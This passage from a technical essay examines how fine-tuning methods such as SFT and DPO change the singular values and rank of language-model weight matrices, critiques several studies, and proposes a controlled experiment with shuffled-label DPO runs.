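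He and Cao tested their description by altering the trained models. When they replaced the instruction-tuned model's singular values with scaled versions of the original ones, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics barely changed, from 85.1% to 85.6%. Accuracy fell to zero when they undid the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices, and recovered to 84.5% when they replaced that rotation with the one from the other side. The two rotations are evidently similar enough to be interchangeable, but we can't infer from this how many directions training changed.

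The shared rotation may also be a general consequence of making small changes to a matrix. Consider a change to a single weight:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.001 \\ 0 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output directions turn by 2.84 degrees and the input directions by 2.87, while the singular values hardly change. Directions with nearly equal singular values turn easily, and they tend to turn together on both sides, even if the weight change has no such symmetry. He and Cao's control was a model of the same architecture with different pretraining data. A random weight change of the same size would be a better control, because it would show how much of the pattern comes from size alone.

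They report the same patterns after GRPO and PPO, which suggests that the patterns are not specific to imitation. They also treat the instruction-tuned Qwen model as an example of supervised training, although its developers applied GRPO after SFT, so the comparison does not fully separate the methods.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, found a less uniform pattern. They fully fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with supervised training on Commonsense170K, a collection of commonsense reasoning questions. The largest singular values grew and the rest stayed nearly the same. The leading directions after training were almost perpendicular to those before, while the lower ones remained closely aligned. They infer that fine-tuning puts new knowledge into a low-dimensional subspace.

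An update with a few strong directions could produce this pattern, but the stable lower singular values don't establish that the update had low rank. A standard inequality limits the movement of every singular value:

$$|s_i(W_0 + \Delta W) - s_i(W_0)| \le \lVert \Delta W \rVert_2$$

A full-rank update with 4,096 equal singular values of 0.01 can't change any singular value of the original matrix by more than 0.01, so most of the spectrum could look unchanged even though the update acted equally in every direction.

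The nearly perpendicular leading directions are harder to interpret. Si and colleagues matched directions by their position in the ranking, so if two directions with similar singular values swapped places, both would appear to have turned by 90 degrees. If the top direction did turn that far, the update's largest singular value must have been at least half the gap between the top two singular values of the original matrix. That would suggest a large update, making a comparison with a DPO run that changes the weights only slightly unfair.

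Differences in data may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) finds that fine-tuning usually rescales singular values only mildly. Larger changes appear mainly when the new data differs strongly from the pretraining data, as when researchers adapt models pretrained on images and text to ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. However, this finding concerns the singular values of the weights, not the rank of their change.

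Si and colleagues trained their model only by imitation. If they are right that its weight update was concentrated in a few directions, that would be evidence against the view that preference training in particular causes low-rank updates.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive experiment would start every run from the same SFT checkpoint and vary only the loss. It would use the same prompts and responses, optimizer, batch order and clipping, and keep the weights in 32 bits throughout. Researchers would repeat it with two sets of preference pairs, one sampled from the starting model and one written by other models. Each set would have four runs:

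| Run | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|
| DPO with the true labels | The effect in question |
| DPO with randomly shuffled labels | The same loss and text, with no preference to learn |
| SFT on the chosen responses | Imitation of the better responses |
| SFT on both responses | Imitation of the same text that DPO uses |

The run with shuffled labels is the most useful control because it removes any consistent information about which response is better but keeps the DPO loss and the component that all hidden states share. That shared component can produce a low stable rank by itself. If the update still had the same low stable rank with shuffled labels, human preferences could not be the cause.

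The runs would reach different update norms after the same number of steps, so researchers would need to save checkpoints often and compare them at equal norms. They should match the norm separately for each matrix where possible, because two runs with the same total norm could distribute it differently across the layers. A run that reaches the target norm early may still differ from one that reaches it late, so researchers should also do a second set of runs, adjusting the learning rates until both norm and step count match.

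At each matched checkpoint, researchers would measure the weight change's stable rank, the top direction's share of its energy, and the number of directions that hold 90% of that energy. They would compare these with random matrices of the same size and repeat the runs with several seeds. To measure functional rank, they would keep the leading directions at their trained strength and count only the improvement over the starting model. Amplifying the directions, as Cai and colleagues did, would let the size of the weight change affect the comparison again.

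If DPO with true labels had a lower stable rank than all three controls on both sets of pairs, that would be good evidence that learning preferences concentrates the update. If both DPO runs had lower values than both SFT runs, that would instead suggest that the form of the loss is responsible. If the main difference were between the two sets of pairs, the source of the responses would be the better explanation. Similar values across all runs and both sets of pairs would suggest a cause that all the runs share, such as Adam or the starting model.

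In Altaf's experiments with 32-bit weights, the stable rank of an SFT update was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and the stable rank of a DPO update was about eight times lower. This rough comparison could suggest that DPO concentrates its changes more, but only if the two updates were similar in size and came from comparable models and data. The matched experiment would be affordable on a model with half a billion weights, the size Altaf used for DPO, but researchers would have to repeat it on a larger model before applying the result to systems such as Tülu 3.
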